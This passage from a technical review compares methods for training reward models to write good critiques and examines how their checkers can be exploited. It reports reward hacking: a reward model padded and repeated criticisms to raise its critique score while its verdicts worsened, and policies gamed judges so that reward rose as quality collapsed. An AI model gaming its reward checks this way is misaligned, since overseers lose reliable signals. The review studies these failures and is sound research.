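Here H is the number of human reasons, I_k is 1 if the model's k-th reason has a match and 0 otherwise, and P_k is the share of the model's first k reasons that have a match. Suppose there are four human reasons and the model lists five. If its first and third reasons match, the score is (1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If its fourth and fifth match instead, the score is (1/4 + 2/5)/4, or 0.16. The model therefore gets a higher score for putting the important reasons first. *EnGRICH* calls this method RC-GRPO, after "rationale consistency".

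In R-Align, Lai and colleagues use their check for bad justifications as a training reward. A critique passes if it includes the decisive reasons from a reference critique. Gemini-3-Pro would have been too expensive for the many checks training requires, so they used the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, whose judgements agreed with Gemini-3-Pro's at an F1 of 84 to 91 per cent.

### Combining the two rewards

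None of the three methods rewards a wrong verdict, however good the critique is. They differ in how they treat a right verdict with a poor critique. RM-NLHF gives any right verdict a reward of 1 and adds a bonus of λ, which is at most 1, if the critique is good. RC-GRPO gives a right verdict a reward equal to the average precision, so the reward is 0 if no reasons match. R-Align gives a reward of 1 only if both the verdict and the critique pass.

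Withholding the reward when a critique is poor penalises lucky guesses more strongly, but it can also leave the model with nothing to learn from. If all eight assessments in a group have poor critiques, they all earn zero, even if some have the right verdict.

The reward still has to depend partly on whether the verdict is correct. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the model began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. RM-NLHF did slightly worse when good critiques earned a bonus even when the verdict was wrong.

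The table compares each method with outcome supervision of the same base model. Each figure is the average accuracy, in percent, over seven benchmarks for RM-NLHF, two for RC-GRPO and three for R-Align, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Method | Base model | Outcome only | With critique reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-NLHF | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.6 | 63.4 |
| RC-GRPO | Qwen3-14B | 76.8 | 82.9 |
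| RC-GRPO | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.3 | 84.6 |
| R-Align | Qwen3-8B | 75.3 | 75.5 |
| R-Align | Qwen3-14B | 76.4 | 78.0 |

RM-NLHF's published average of 64.8 leaves out one of the seven benchmarks, and the model did relatively badly on that one. Including it reduces the gain over outcome supervision from 3.2 points to 1.9.

Critiques improved more consistently than accuracy. For R-Align's 8B model, the share of correct verdicts that had bad justifications was 10 percentage points lower on HelpSteer3 than with outcome supervision, but accuracy was almost the same. RC-GRPO training raised the share of human reasons matched on HelpSteer3 from 25 to 37 per cent. On creative writing, which it hadn't trained on, the share rose only from 24 to 25 per cent, though outcome supervision lowered it to 17.

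### Training on pairs without human critiques

Human critiques are scarce, and only 36,000 of RM-NLHF's 164,000 training pairs had one. Rewarding critiques on those pairs and using outcome supervision for the rest did worse than using outcome supervision on all the pairs, possibly because the same kind of critique then earned different rewards depending on which dataset the pair came from.

RM-NLHF therefore trains a second model, called MetaRM, to predict the reward where no human critique exists. A small output layer in MetaRM computes a score from the prompt, both responses and the critique. This layer is much like the reward head in a critic-based reward model, except that the score is for the critique instead of a response.

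MetaRM has to keep learning along with the model it grades. Training changes the model's critiques, so a fixed MetaRM, which learned from the early ones, gradually becomes less accurate. Updating MetaRM at every step kept its accuracy high. This had a smaller effect on the reward model, whose average accuracy was 0.6 to 0.8 points higher than with a fixed MetaRM.

Lai and colleagues fill the gap with synthetic critiques. As in their benchmark, Gemini-3-Pro writes a justification for the preference label or, where several human reviews exist, merges them. Every training pair therefore has a reference critique, though it does not always contain the annotators' own reasons.

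A scorer can also learn from human ratings of critiques, without any reference. *ReasonEdit* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this for image editing. Nine language models wrote about 114,000 critiques of edited images, and trained raters scored each critique for logic, accuracy and usefulness. A 4-billion-parameter model, RE-Reward, learned to predict the scores. Its rank correlation with the human accuracy ratings was 0.93, compared with 0.86 for Gemini-3-Flash, a general-purpose model.

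Chen and colleagues then used RE-Reward to train a model that evaluates image edits. The model writes four critiques of each edit, and each critique's reward is a weighted sum of the three predicted scores, with accuracy weighted most. The model also scores each edit numerically, but by their description it computes these scores from the network's state at the end of the prompt, before it writes anything. A better critique therefore can't directly improve the edit's scores, though training on critiques could still improve the layers that both outputs share.

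### Rubrics learned from human critiques

RM-NLHF and RC-GRPO reduce a human critique to one number. The model can learn from that number which of its critiques was better, but not what was missing from the others. *EnGRICH*, a later paper, keeps more of the detail by turning human critiques into rubrics, which list the key points that a good critique of a particular response pair should cover.

EnGRICH has two helper models, each a small set of weights added to the same base model that the reward model uses. The rubric generator writes the key points for a pair, and the verifier labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the critique.

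The helpers first learn from 12,000 pairs with human critiques. Another language model, Qwen3.7-Max, extracts the key points from each human critique, and the rubric generator learns to write these points from the prompt and responses alone. The verifier then learns to label critiques against the generated rubrics, also from Qwen3.7-Max's examples. The reward model trains on these 12,000 pairs and on 48,000 others that have only a preference label. After training, it works without the helpers.

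The score for a critique is its Keypoint-F1. With m matched, u missing and e incorrect key points, the precision and recall defined earlier combine to

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

If the rubric is the expert's four points about the Tips advertisements, a critique might correctly report the excess length and the missing product name, not mention the hashtags, and wrongly claim that the second response includes the idea of playing in advance. Then m = 2, u = 1 and e = 1, so q = 4/7, or 0.57. If the critique left out the false claim, q would rise to 4/6, or 0.67. If it correctly reported that the idea was missing, q would be 6/7, or 0.86. A false statement about a key point therefore lowers q more than silence does, provided that the critique gets at least one other point right.

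The total reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \lambda q & \text{if the verdict is right} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \end{cases}$$

An assessment in an invalid format gets −1. Because q is never negative, every correct verdict earns at least 1, and a good critique can't make up for a wrong verdict.

The critique score is most useful when every verdict in a group is right, because outcome supervision alone would give all the assessments the same reward and the model would learn nothing from them. This happens often, since a model that is right 90 per cent of the time on some pair will be right in all eight attempts 43 per cent of the time. If four assessments with the right verdict have Keypoint-F1 scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and λ is 0.5 (an invented value), their rewards are 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4. Training then makes the two better critiques more likely and the other two less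 likely.

If all the verdicts in a group are wrong, every reward is zero. EnGRICH then picks one of the failed assessments at random and has the model revise it. The prompt for this revision includes the rubric and the verifier's labels, but not the correct verdict. If the revision reaches the correct verdict, it replaces the original. Training then makes the revision more likely in response to the ordinary prompt, so that the model can learn to write such a critique without the rubric.

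This step reintroduces some of the original flaw because it accepts a revision if the verdict is right, whether or not the critique has improved. There are only two responses to choose between, so any revision that switches from the wrong one to the other will pass. Even if its critique is poor, it will earn a reward of at least 1 while the rest of the group earns nothing.

The rubric generator continues to learn during this training. It writes several rubrics for each pair, and each rubric earns a reward according to how well it ranks the reward model's critiques. For a critique i that should rank above critique j, the reward is

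$$\log \sigma(q_i - q_j)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with critiques in place of responses. If a rubric gives the better critique 0.7 and the worse one 0.3, the rubric receives −0.51. If the scores are reversed, it receives −0.91. On pairs with human critiques, the target ranking puts critiques with correct verdicts first, then orders critiques by how well they cover the human key points. On the other 48,000 pairs, the ranking only puts critiques with correct verdicts above those with wrong ones.

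### Results for EnGRICH

The next table shows average percentage accuracy over seven benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 62.91 | 63.10 |
| Imitation of human critiques | 61.41 | 65.20 |
| Outcome supervision | 65.93 | 67.44 |
| RC-GRPO | 65.86 | 66.60 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.25 | 67.21 |
| EnGRICH | 69.22 | 70.32 |

EnGRICH beat outcome supervision by 3.3 points with the smaller model and 2.9 with the larger one. The earlier methods did no better than outcome supervision on average, a much weaker result than in their own papers. RC-GRPO needs human critiques, so it could use only 12,000 of the 60,000 pairs, while RM-NLHF used all of them. Given that disadvantage, coming within a point of outcome supervision was a reasonable result for RC-GRPO. A competitor reimplemented both methods and may not have gotten the best results from them.

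Imitating human critiques lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 1.5 points and raised Gemma3-12B's by 2.1. Most of Qwen's loss came from RewardBench 2, where it fell from 52 to 46 per cent, and RM-Bench, where it fell from 70 to 65. Gemma started at only 44 per cent on RewardBench 2 and rose to 53. Perhaps imitation replaces a model's own way of judging with one learned from a fairly small set of examples, which helps only if the original was worse. CLoud and Critic-RM learn their critiques entirely by imitation, so even a good source of critiques may not make them more accurate.

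### Do better critiques produce better verdicts?

*EnGRICH* also reports results for Gemma3-12B with one part of the method removed, which tests the link between critique quality and accuracy. In the table, agreement is the F1 between the model's critiques and human ones, and the last column is the share of correct verdicts that came with an unreliable critique. Both come from HelpSteer3. All figures are percentages.

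| Version | Accuracy, seven benchmarks | Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Agreement | Unreliable critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 70.32 | 77.71 | 19.4 | 17.1 |
| No guided revision | 69.29 | 77.31 | 18.2 | 19.9 |
| No critique reward | 68.15 | 76.74 | 15.0 | 25.8 |
| Critique supervision only on pairs with human critiques | 67.36 | 77.15 | 17.4 | 22.1 |
| Frozen rubric generator | 66.68 | 76.98 | 16.4 | 23.0 |

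Removing the critique reward lowered critique quality the most, but average accuracy fell furthest when the rubric generator was frozen. A model can therefore write worse critiques than another and still be more accurate. Even so, in eight of the ten pairs of versions, the one with better critiques also had higher average accuracy.

The link looks stronger on HelpSteer3 alone, where all five versions rank in the same order by accuracy and by critique quality. This comparison is fairer because both measures come from the same dataset. The average over seven benchmarks includes tasks on which nobody measured critique quality, and the frozen rubric generator may have harmed critiques more on those tasks than on HelpSteer3, where it had learned from human examples. But the HelpSteer3 accuracies all fall within one point of each other, so the matching order could be partly due to chance.

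The two least accurate versions also did slightly worse than plain outcome supervision, which scored 67.44. The model was less accurate with a frozen rubric generator than with no critique supervision on the 48,000 label-only pairs. Rubrics that aren't adapted to new kinds of data may therefore be worse than none. RM-NLHF's results with a fixed MetaRM are similar, although the fixed version still did better than no MetaRM.

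### Who checks the checker?

Each method relies on other models to decide which critiques to reward. In EnGRICH, a human critique passes through Qwen3.7-Max, the rubric generator and the verifier before it affects the reward model. An error at any stage can lead to rewarding a bad critique or penalising a good one.

The direct evidence about these checkers is limited. GPT-5-mini's agreement in the RM-NLHF test was 86 per cent (42 of 49 critiques), and with so small a sample its true error rate could easily be 5 or 25 per cent. Wang and colleagues found that two matching models gave nearly identical scores, so the choice of matcher matters little, but both models could make the same mistakes. They also checked by hand 93 of GPT-5's lists of human reasons and found them faithful to the originals.

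Training gives the reward model many chances to exploit a checker's weaknesses. An early version of RM-NLHF rewarded recall, the share of human arguments that the critique covered, and the model learned to write as many criticisms as possible. Switching to F1 prevented this for a while, but in long training runs the model began to repeat the same criticism, and its critique reward rose while its verdicts got worse. RM-NLHF then had the checker look for repetition first and give any repetitive critique a score of zero. EnGRICH's score could have a different weakness, because it covers only the key points and so doesn't discourage the model from inventing other faults.

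Checking the finished model with the checker used in training would hide such problems. Wang and colleagues used a small Qwen model for training and DeepSeek-R1 for the final measurement, while EnGRICH's final measurements came from GPT-5.5. R-Align's evaluation is less independent because Gemini-3-Pro wrote or compiled the reference critiques for both training and testing and also judged the final results. Some of R-Align's improvement could therefore come from learning which reasons Gemini-3-Pro tends to give, although Lai and colleagues did validate Gemini-3-Pro's judgements against human annotators.

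Comparing a critique with a reference can also leave a valid reason unrewarded because the reference lacks it. Lai and colleagues consider this a minor problem in practice, because strong models from several developers mostly gave the same decisive reasons as the references. Those models agreed less on HelpSteer3, where the references came from human reviews, than on RewardBench 2, where Gemini-3-Pro wrote them.

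Human ratings, as in *ReasonEdit*, don't need a reference but are noisy. Chen and colleagues excluded one of their five raters for giving almost everything a high score. The other four ranked the critiques fairly similarly but agreed only moderately on the scores.

For the label-only pairs in EnGRICH, the checker itself learns from verdicts. Suppose critiques that call the winning response "more detailed" usually reach the right verdict because annotators tended to prefer longer responses. A rubric that lists greater detail as a key point would then rank the critiques well and earn a high reward, and the reward model would learn to mention detail. The rubric generator also trains on human critiques throughout, which should limit this, but the preference labels alone don't show whether a critique's reason is good or just a shortcut that works equally well.

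### What this means for reward heads

The accuracy gains in this work come from generative reward models, so it is an inference that the lesson also applies to a critic-based model with a reward head.

LatentRM, Lee and colleagues' model that combines a reward head with reinforcement learning, probably shares the flaw in outcome supervision. It rewards its critic when the head ranks the responses correctly, which the head may do even if the critique is worthless, as CLoud's did with the answer −1. But LatentRM's reward is the log-probability of the correct ranking, so a critique gets a higher reward if it makes the head more confident of that ranking. Outcome supervision of a written verdict instead gives every correct choice the same reward.

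A developer could add a critique score such as Keypoint-F1 to LatentRM's reward. This might improve the critiques without improving the response scores, since a reward head can score a response without using the critique. The head would also have to keep training on fresh critiques, as LatentRM's already does, so that its scoring keeps up with changes in the critic's writing. Critics such as those in CLoud and Critic-RM assess each response separately, so the developer would first have to turn comparative key points into points about a single response. For example, "Only the second response meets the limit" would become "The response is too long" for the first response and "The response is within the limit" for the second.

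## Using the scores to select and train responses

A benchmark tests a reward model on response pairs chosen in advance. In use, the model's scores determine which response a user receives, or which kinds of response a language model learns to write. Both uses favour the highest-scoring responses, including any that the reward model scored too highly by mistake.

### How selection multiplies a blind spot

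Suppose 5 per cent of a language model's responses contain a persuasive error that the critic always misses, and the reward head scores these responses above all the sound ones. If 5 per cent of the rejected responses in a benchmark have this error, the reward model loses 5 points of accuracy. In best-of-16, the chance that at least one response has it is

$$1 - 0.95^{16} = 0.56$$

so the reward model picks a flawed response for 56 per cent of prompts. The opposite mistake is much cheaper. If the reward model underrates 5 per cent of the good responses, there is usually another good one among the 16. Preference accuracy counts both mistakes equally.

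Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse, because the language model being trained (the policy) adapts to the scores. If each round of training multiplied the odds of the flawed kind of response by 1.5 (an invented figure), its share would grow from 5 to 75 per cent in ten rounds. Best-of-16 can make any given response at most 16 times as likely, so an error that occurs once in a million responses stays rare, but reinforcement learning has no such cap. Good best-of-N results are therefore only weak evidence that a reward model is safe to train against. Lai and colleagues note that scores on RewardBench 2 correlated strongly with best-of-N results but often failed to predict how good a policy would be after RLHF.

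### Best-of-16 with CLoud and Critic-RM

Ankner and colleagues tested selection on ArenaHard, a set of 500 demanding user requests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote up to 16 responses to each request, and the reward model picked one. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct then compared the chosen response with one from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The results varied a lot with the responses sampled, so the researchers averaged them over four sets of responses.

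When choosing from 16 responses, CLoud achieved a higher win rate than the scalar model, by 1.84 percentage points at 8 billion parameters and 0.89 points at 70 billion. Its leads in accuracy on RewardBench were larger, at 4.65 and 5.84 points. The two scales aren't directly comparable, since a better pick raises the win rate only if it turns a loss into a win. Both reward models probably also chose the same response, or equally good ones, for many requests. Still, the 70B model had the larger gain in accuracy but the smaller gain in win rate.

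The test favoured CLoud in two ways. The 405B model that judged the picks had also supplied the preference labels and critiques for training. Both reward models learned its preferences from the labels, but only CLoud learned from its critiques, so CLoud's picks may have suited this judge better without being better for a user. The responses also came from the same model that had written CLoud's training responses, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy's responses would gradually become less like the ones CLoud was trained on.

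Training the reward head on the 405B model's critiques instead of CLoud's own lowered the win rate by 3.31 points at 8B and 1.56 at 70B. These losses were larger than CLoud's leads over the scalar models, so both teacher-forced models selected worse responses than the scalar models did, by about 1.5 and 0.7 points. A developer who had looked only at RewardBench would have expected the opposite at 70B, because the teacher-forced model was about 2.8 points more accurate there than the scalar model, though the 0.7-point gap in win rate could be chance.

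Yu and colleagues ran best-of-16 on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that a language model marks out of ten, with responses from the 8B and 70B Llama-3.1-Instruct models. Both versions of Critic-RM picked better responses than the scalar model and the retrained CLoud. The results appear only in a bar chart with a labelled scale from 8.00 to 8.75, so the differences were fractions of a mark.

### Score gaps as training weights

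In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang and colleagues use their critic-based reward model in a more limited role. They train the policy with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs directly instead of generating new responses and scoring them. For a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma(\beta \Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

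Here π is the policy and π_ref is a frozen copy from before training. Δ measures how far training has shifted the policy towards the chosen response, and β is normally a constant.

Zhang and colleagues train on every pair of responses that the annotators ranked differently, so a narrow preference for the third-best response over the fourth appears alongside a clear preference for the best over the worst. To give clear preferences more influence, they make β depend on the gap δ between the reward model's scores for the two responses:

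$$\beta(\delta) = \beta_{\text{ori}}\big(1 + w(1 - e^{-k\delta})\big)$$

The default β_ori is 0.1. The parameter w sets the largest possible increase in β, and k sets how quickly β approaches its maximum as the gap grows. If w and k are both 0.5 (invented values), a gap of 1 gives a β of 0.120, a gap of 4 gives 0.143, and β never exceeds 0.15.

If the reward model ranks a pair in the opposite order to the annotators, δ is negative and the formula alone would push β below the default. But Zhang and colleagues keep β between β_ori and (1 + w)β_ori, so such a pair should get the default. Only the annotators decide which response the policy should prefer, and the reward model affects how strongly the policy learns that preference.

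This design tests whether the size of a score gap is informative, which preference accuracy doesn't measure. Fixing the responses before training also prevents the policy from exploiting the critic by generating new responses that the critic overrates.

Calling β a weight is slightly misleading, though, because the strength of the push on Δ is βσ(−βΔ), which also depends on Δ. At the start, when Δ is 0, the pair with the larger score gap in the example gets the stronger push, 0.072 against 0.060. By the time Δ reaches 20, its push is weaker, 0.008 against 0.010. A larger score gap therefore makes the policy learn a preference faster at first but stop sooner.

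Zhang and colleagues report that this weighting added to the gains from their dataset. Their main results don't measure how much it added, because they compare the fully trained policy with the original one. For example, average unsafe behaviour in LLaVA-OV-7B fell from 40.2 to 13.9 per cent, but the human preference pairs could account for most of that drop.

They also tried using only reward models to determine the preferences. LLaVA-OV-7B wrote eight responses to each question, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the resulting pairs. Better reward models improved the results only marginally, and the results were far worse than with human-annotated pairs. This comparison is unfair to the reward models because the human-annotated responses came from stronger models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even a perfect reward model can't choose a correct response if all eight are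 wrong.

### Policies trained on EnGRICH's verdicts

*EnGRICH* trains policies on a reward model's judgements of new responses. Each policy started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and trained for 100 steps on HelpSteer3 prompts. The reward models were versions of Gemma3-12B that differed only in their training. The table shows the scores of the starting policy and of the policy trained with each reward model.

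| Test | Starting policy | Outcome supervision | RC-GRPO | RM-NLHF | EnGRICH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 84.84 | 83.73 | 83.55 | 84.10 | 87.06 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 39.63 | 40.54 | 40.21 | 40.43 | 42.80 |
| Arena-Hard v2 | 15.24 | 19.19 | 18.87 | 19.74 | 21.43 |

IFEval is the most informative of the three tests because simple programs check whether each response obeys its instructions, such as a word limit, so a persuasive tone can't raise the score. On the other two, a language model judges the responses and may share the reward model's biases. With outcome supervision, the policy improved on both judged tests and got slightly worse on IFEval, as would be expected if it had learned to write responses the judges rate highly but had become worse at following instructions. With EnGRICH, which also rewards critiques for covering the key points, the policy improved on all three.

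The decline is small, however. The IFEval scores fit a test with 541 prompts, so outcome supervision lost 6 prompts and EnGRICH gained 12. A loss of 6 could easily be chance, though the policies trained with RC-GRPO and RM-NLHF also lost a few. EnGRICH's 18-prompt advantage over outcome supervision is more convincing, but its reward model's more accurate verdicts may explain part of it.

### When the reward rises and the policy gets worse

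Lai and colleagues compared two judges from their benchmark, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. The two were about equally accurate, but RRM-32B more often gave a bad justification for a correct verdict. They then used each judge to train a separate copy of Qwen3-8B. The judge compared each of the copy's responses with one that another model had written in advance, and the reward was 1 if the copy's response won and −1 if it lost.

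The reward rose steadily in both runs, so it would not have shown a developer that the policy kept improving on outside tests with Qwen3-14B as the judge, while its average score collapsed with RRM-32B. Longer answers alone do not explain these results, because both runs treated an answer as a loss if it exceeded the reference answer's length by more than 40 to 60 per cent, depending on the length of the reference.

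Lai and colleagues then asked which measure of a judge best predicts the quality of the policy it trains. Their fidelity score is the share of all pairs for which the judge gets both the verdict and the decisive reasons right. It correlated with the policy's average score at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark used to measure fidelity. Verdict accuracy alone correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38.

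Much of that contrast comes from one judge, RRM-32B. The published correlations cover it and the six judges in the table below. Without it, the correlations for fidelity are 0.81 to 0.92, and those for accuracy rise to between 0.65 and 0.81. Fidelity is still the better predictor, but by a much smaller margin, and six judges are too few to be sure of it. The 14B judge with outcome supervision is a counterexample, because it had lower fidelity than untrained Qwen3-14B on all three benchmarks, yet its policy scored slightly higher.

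The table groups the eight tests of the policies by how they are marked. Five have automatic checks: two mathematics tests, a science test, a coding test and IFBench, which tests instruction following. Language models mark the other three. All figures are averages calculated from the published results.

| Judge | Automatic checks | Marked by a language model | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 57.8 | 47.4 | 53.9 |
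| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 57.2 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, outcome supervision | 53.7 | 64.1 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Align | 55.4 | 66.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 56.0 | 64.4 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, outcome supervision | 55.8 | 65.2 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, R-Align | 57.0 | 69.5 | 61.7 |

Every policy improved on the tests marked by language models and got worse, on average, on those with automatic checks. Lai and colleagues call this decline the "alignment tax", a known tendency for preference training to weaken skills such as mathematics. R-Align, which withholds the reward from judgements with bad justifications, led to a smaller average decline than outcome supervision at both sizes, but not on every test. With the 8B R-Align judge, the policy's IFBench score fell from 32.0 to 26.9, lower than with any other judge in the table.

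Fidelity mainly predicts the gains on tests marked by language models. Across the six judges, fidelity on HelpSteer3 has a correlation of 0.84 with results on those tests but only 0.32 with results on the automatically scored ones, which accuracy predicts about as well (0.42). Some of the gains are probably real, since preference training is meant to improve conversation and writing. But a judge that gives the same reasons as a strong language model may also teach a policy to write responses that such models rate highly.

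### Are critics harder to exploit?

A critique could make a reward model harder to exploit, because a critic that checks the content might detect that a polished answer is wrong. This would be consistent with generative reward models outperforming scalar ones on the hard pairs in RM-Bench.

But surface features of a response, such as a confident tone, extra detail or tidy layout, can bias language models that judge text, including the critic. If the critique treats these features as signs of quality, it can lead the reward head to score the response too highly. This is more likely if the head relies heavily on critiques, as a teacher-forced one may. The collapse with RRM-32B shows that a judge that reasons in writing can still be exploited.

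The evidence doesn't show which effect is larger. The policy experiments in *EnGRICH* and by Lai and colleagues compare generative judges with one another, not with scalar models, and none of these judges has a reward head. This could matter because once a policy beats the reference answer almost every time, a reward of 1 or −1 provides little signal for further change. A reward head's score has no fixed maximum, so the policy can keep raising its score by exaggerating whatever the head overrates.

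To test whether a critic-based reward model is harder to exploit than a scalar one, researchers could train both on the same pairs, train a policy against each, and regularly evaluate both policies with automatic checks and human judges. The critic-based model would be harder to exploit if its policy could reach a higher reward before the quality of its responses began to fall. Developers could also read the critiques of the highest-scoring responses during training. A growing share of critiques praising the same feature would be an early warning of exploitation.

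### Waiting for the critique

The extra tokens matter most in reinforcement learning, because the policy generates new responses at every step and can't learn from them until they have scores. If a response is 400 tokens long, its critique is 300, and both models generate tokens at the same speed, critiques make the generation phase 75 per cent longer. If the policy reasons for 8,000 tokens before each answer, the same critique adds less than 4 per cent, although 300 tokens may be too few to check that much reasoning.

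Critiquing only the difficult responses, as Wu and colleagues' system does by reasoning when unsure, would save computation but not necessarily much time. If the policy updates only after a whole batch has been scored, one slow critique can delay the update. Developers can instead let the policy start on the next batch while the critic finishes, but the policy then trains on responses from a slightly older version of itself.

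DPO with margin weighting largely avoids the delay because the reward model can critique every response once, before training begins. The MM-RLHF dataset has about 115,000 responses, assuming four for each image or safety question and three for each video question. At 300 tokens per critique, the reward model would generate about 35 million tokens.

A fair comparison of reward models in best-of-N uses the same amount of computation for each. Critiques of 16 responses take 4,800 tokens, enough to write 12 more responses of 400 tokens, so a developer could instead use a scalar model to choose from 28 responses. Ankner and colleagues compared CLoud with the scalar model only at equal numbers of responses, where CLoud led by 0.89 to 1.84 points. It isn't clear that CLoud would still win if the scalar model had 12 more responses to choose from.
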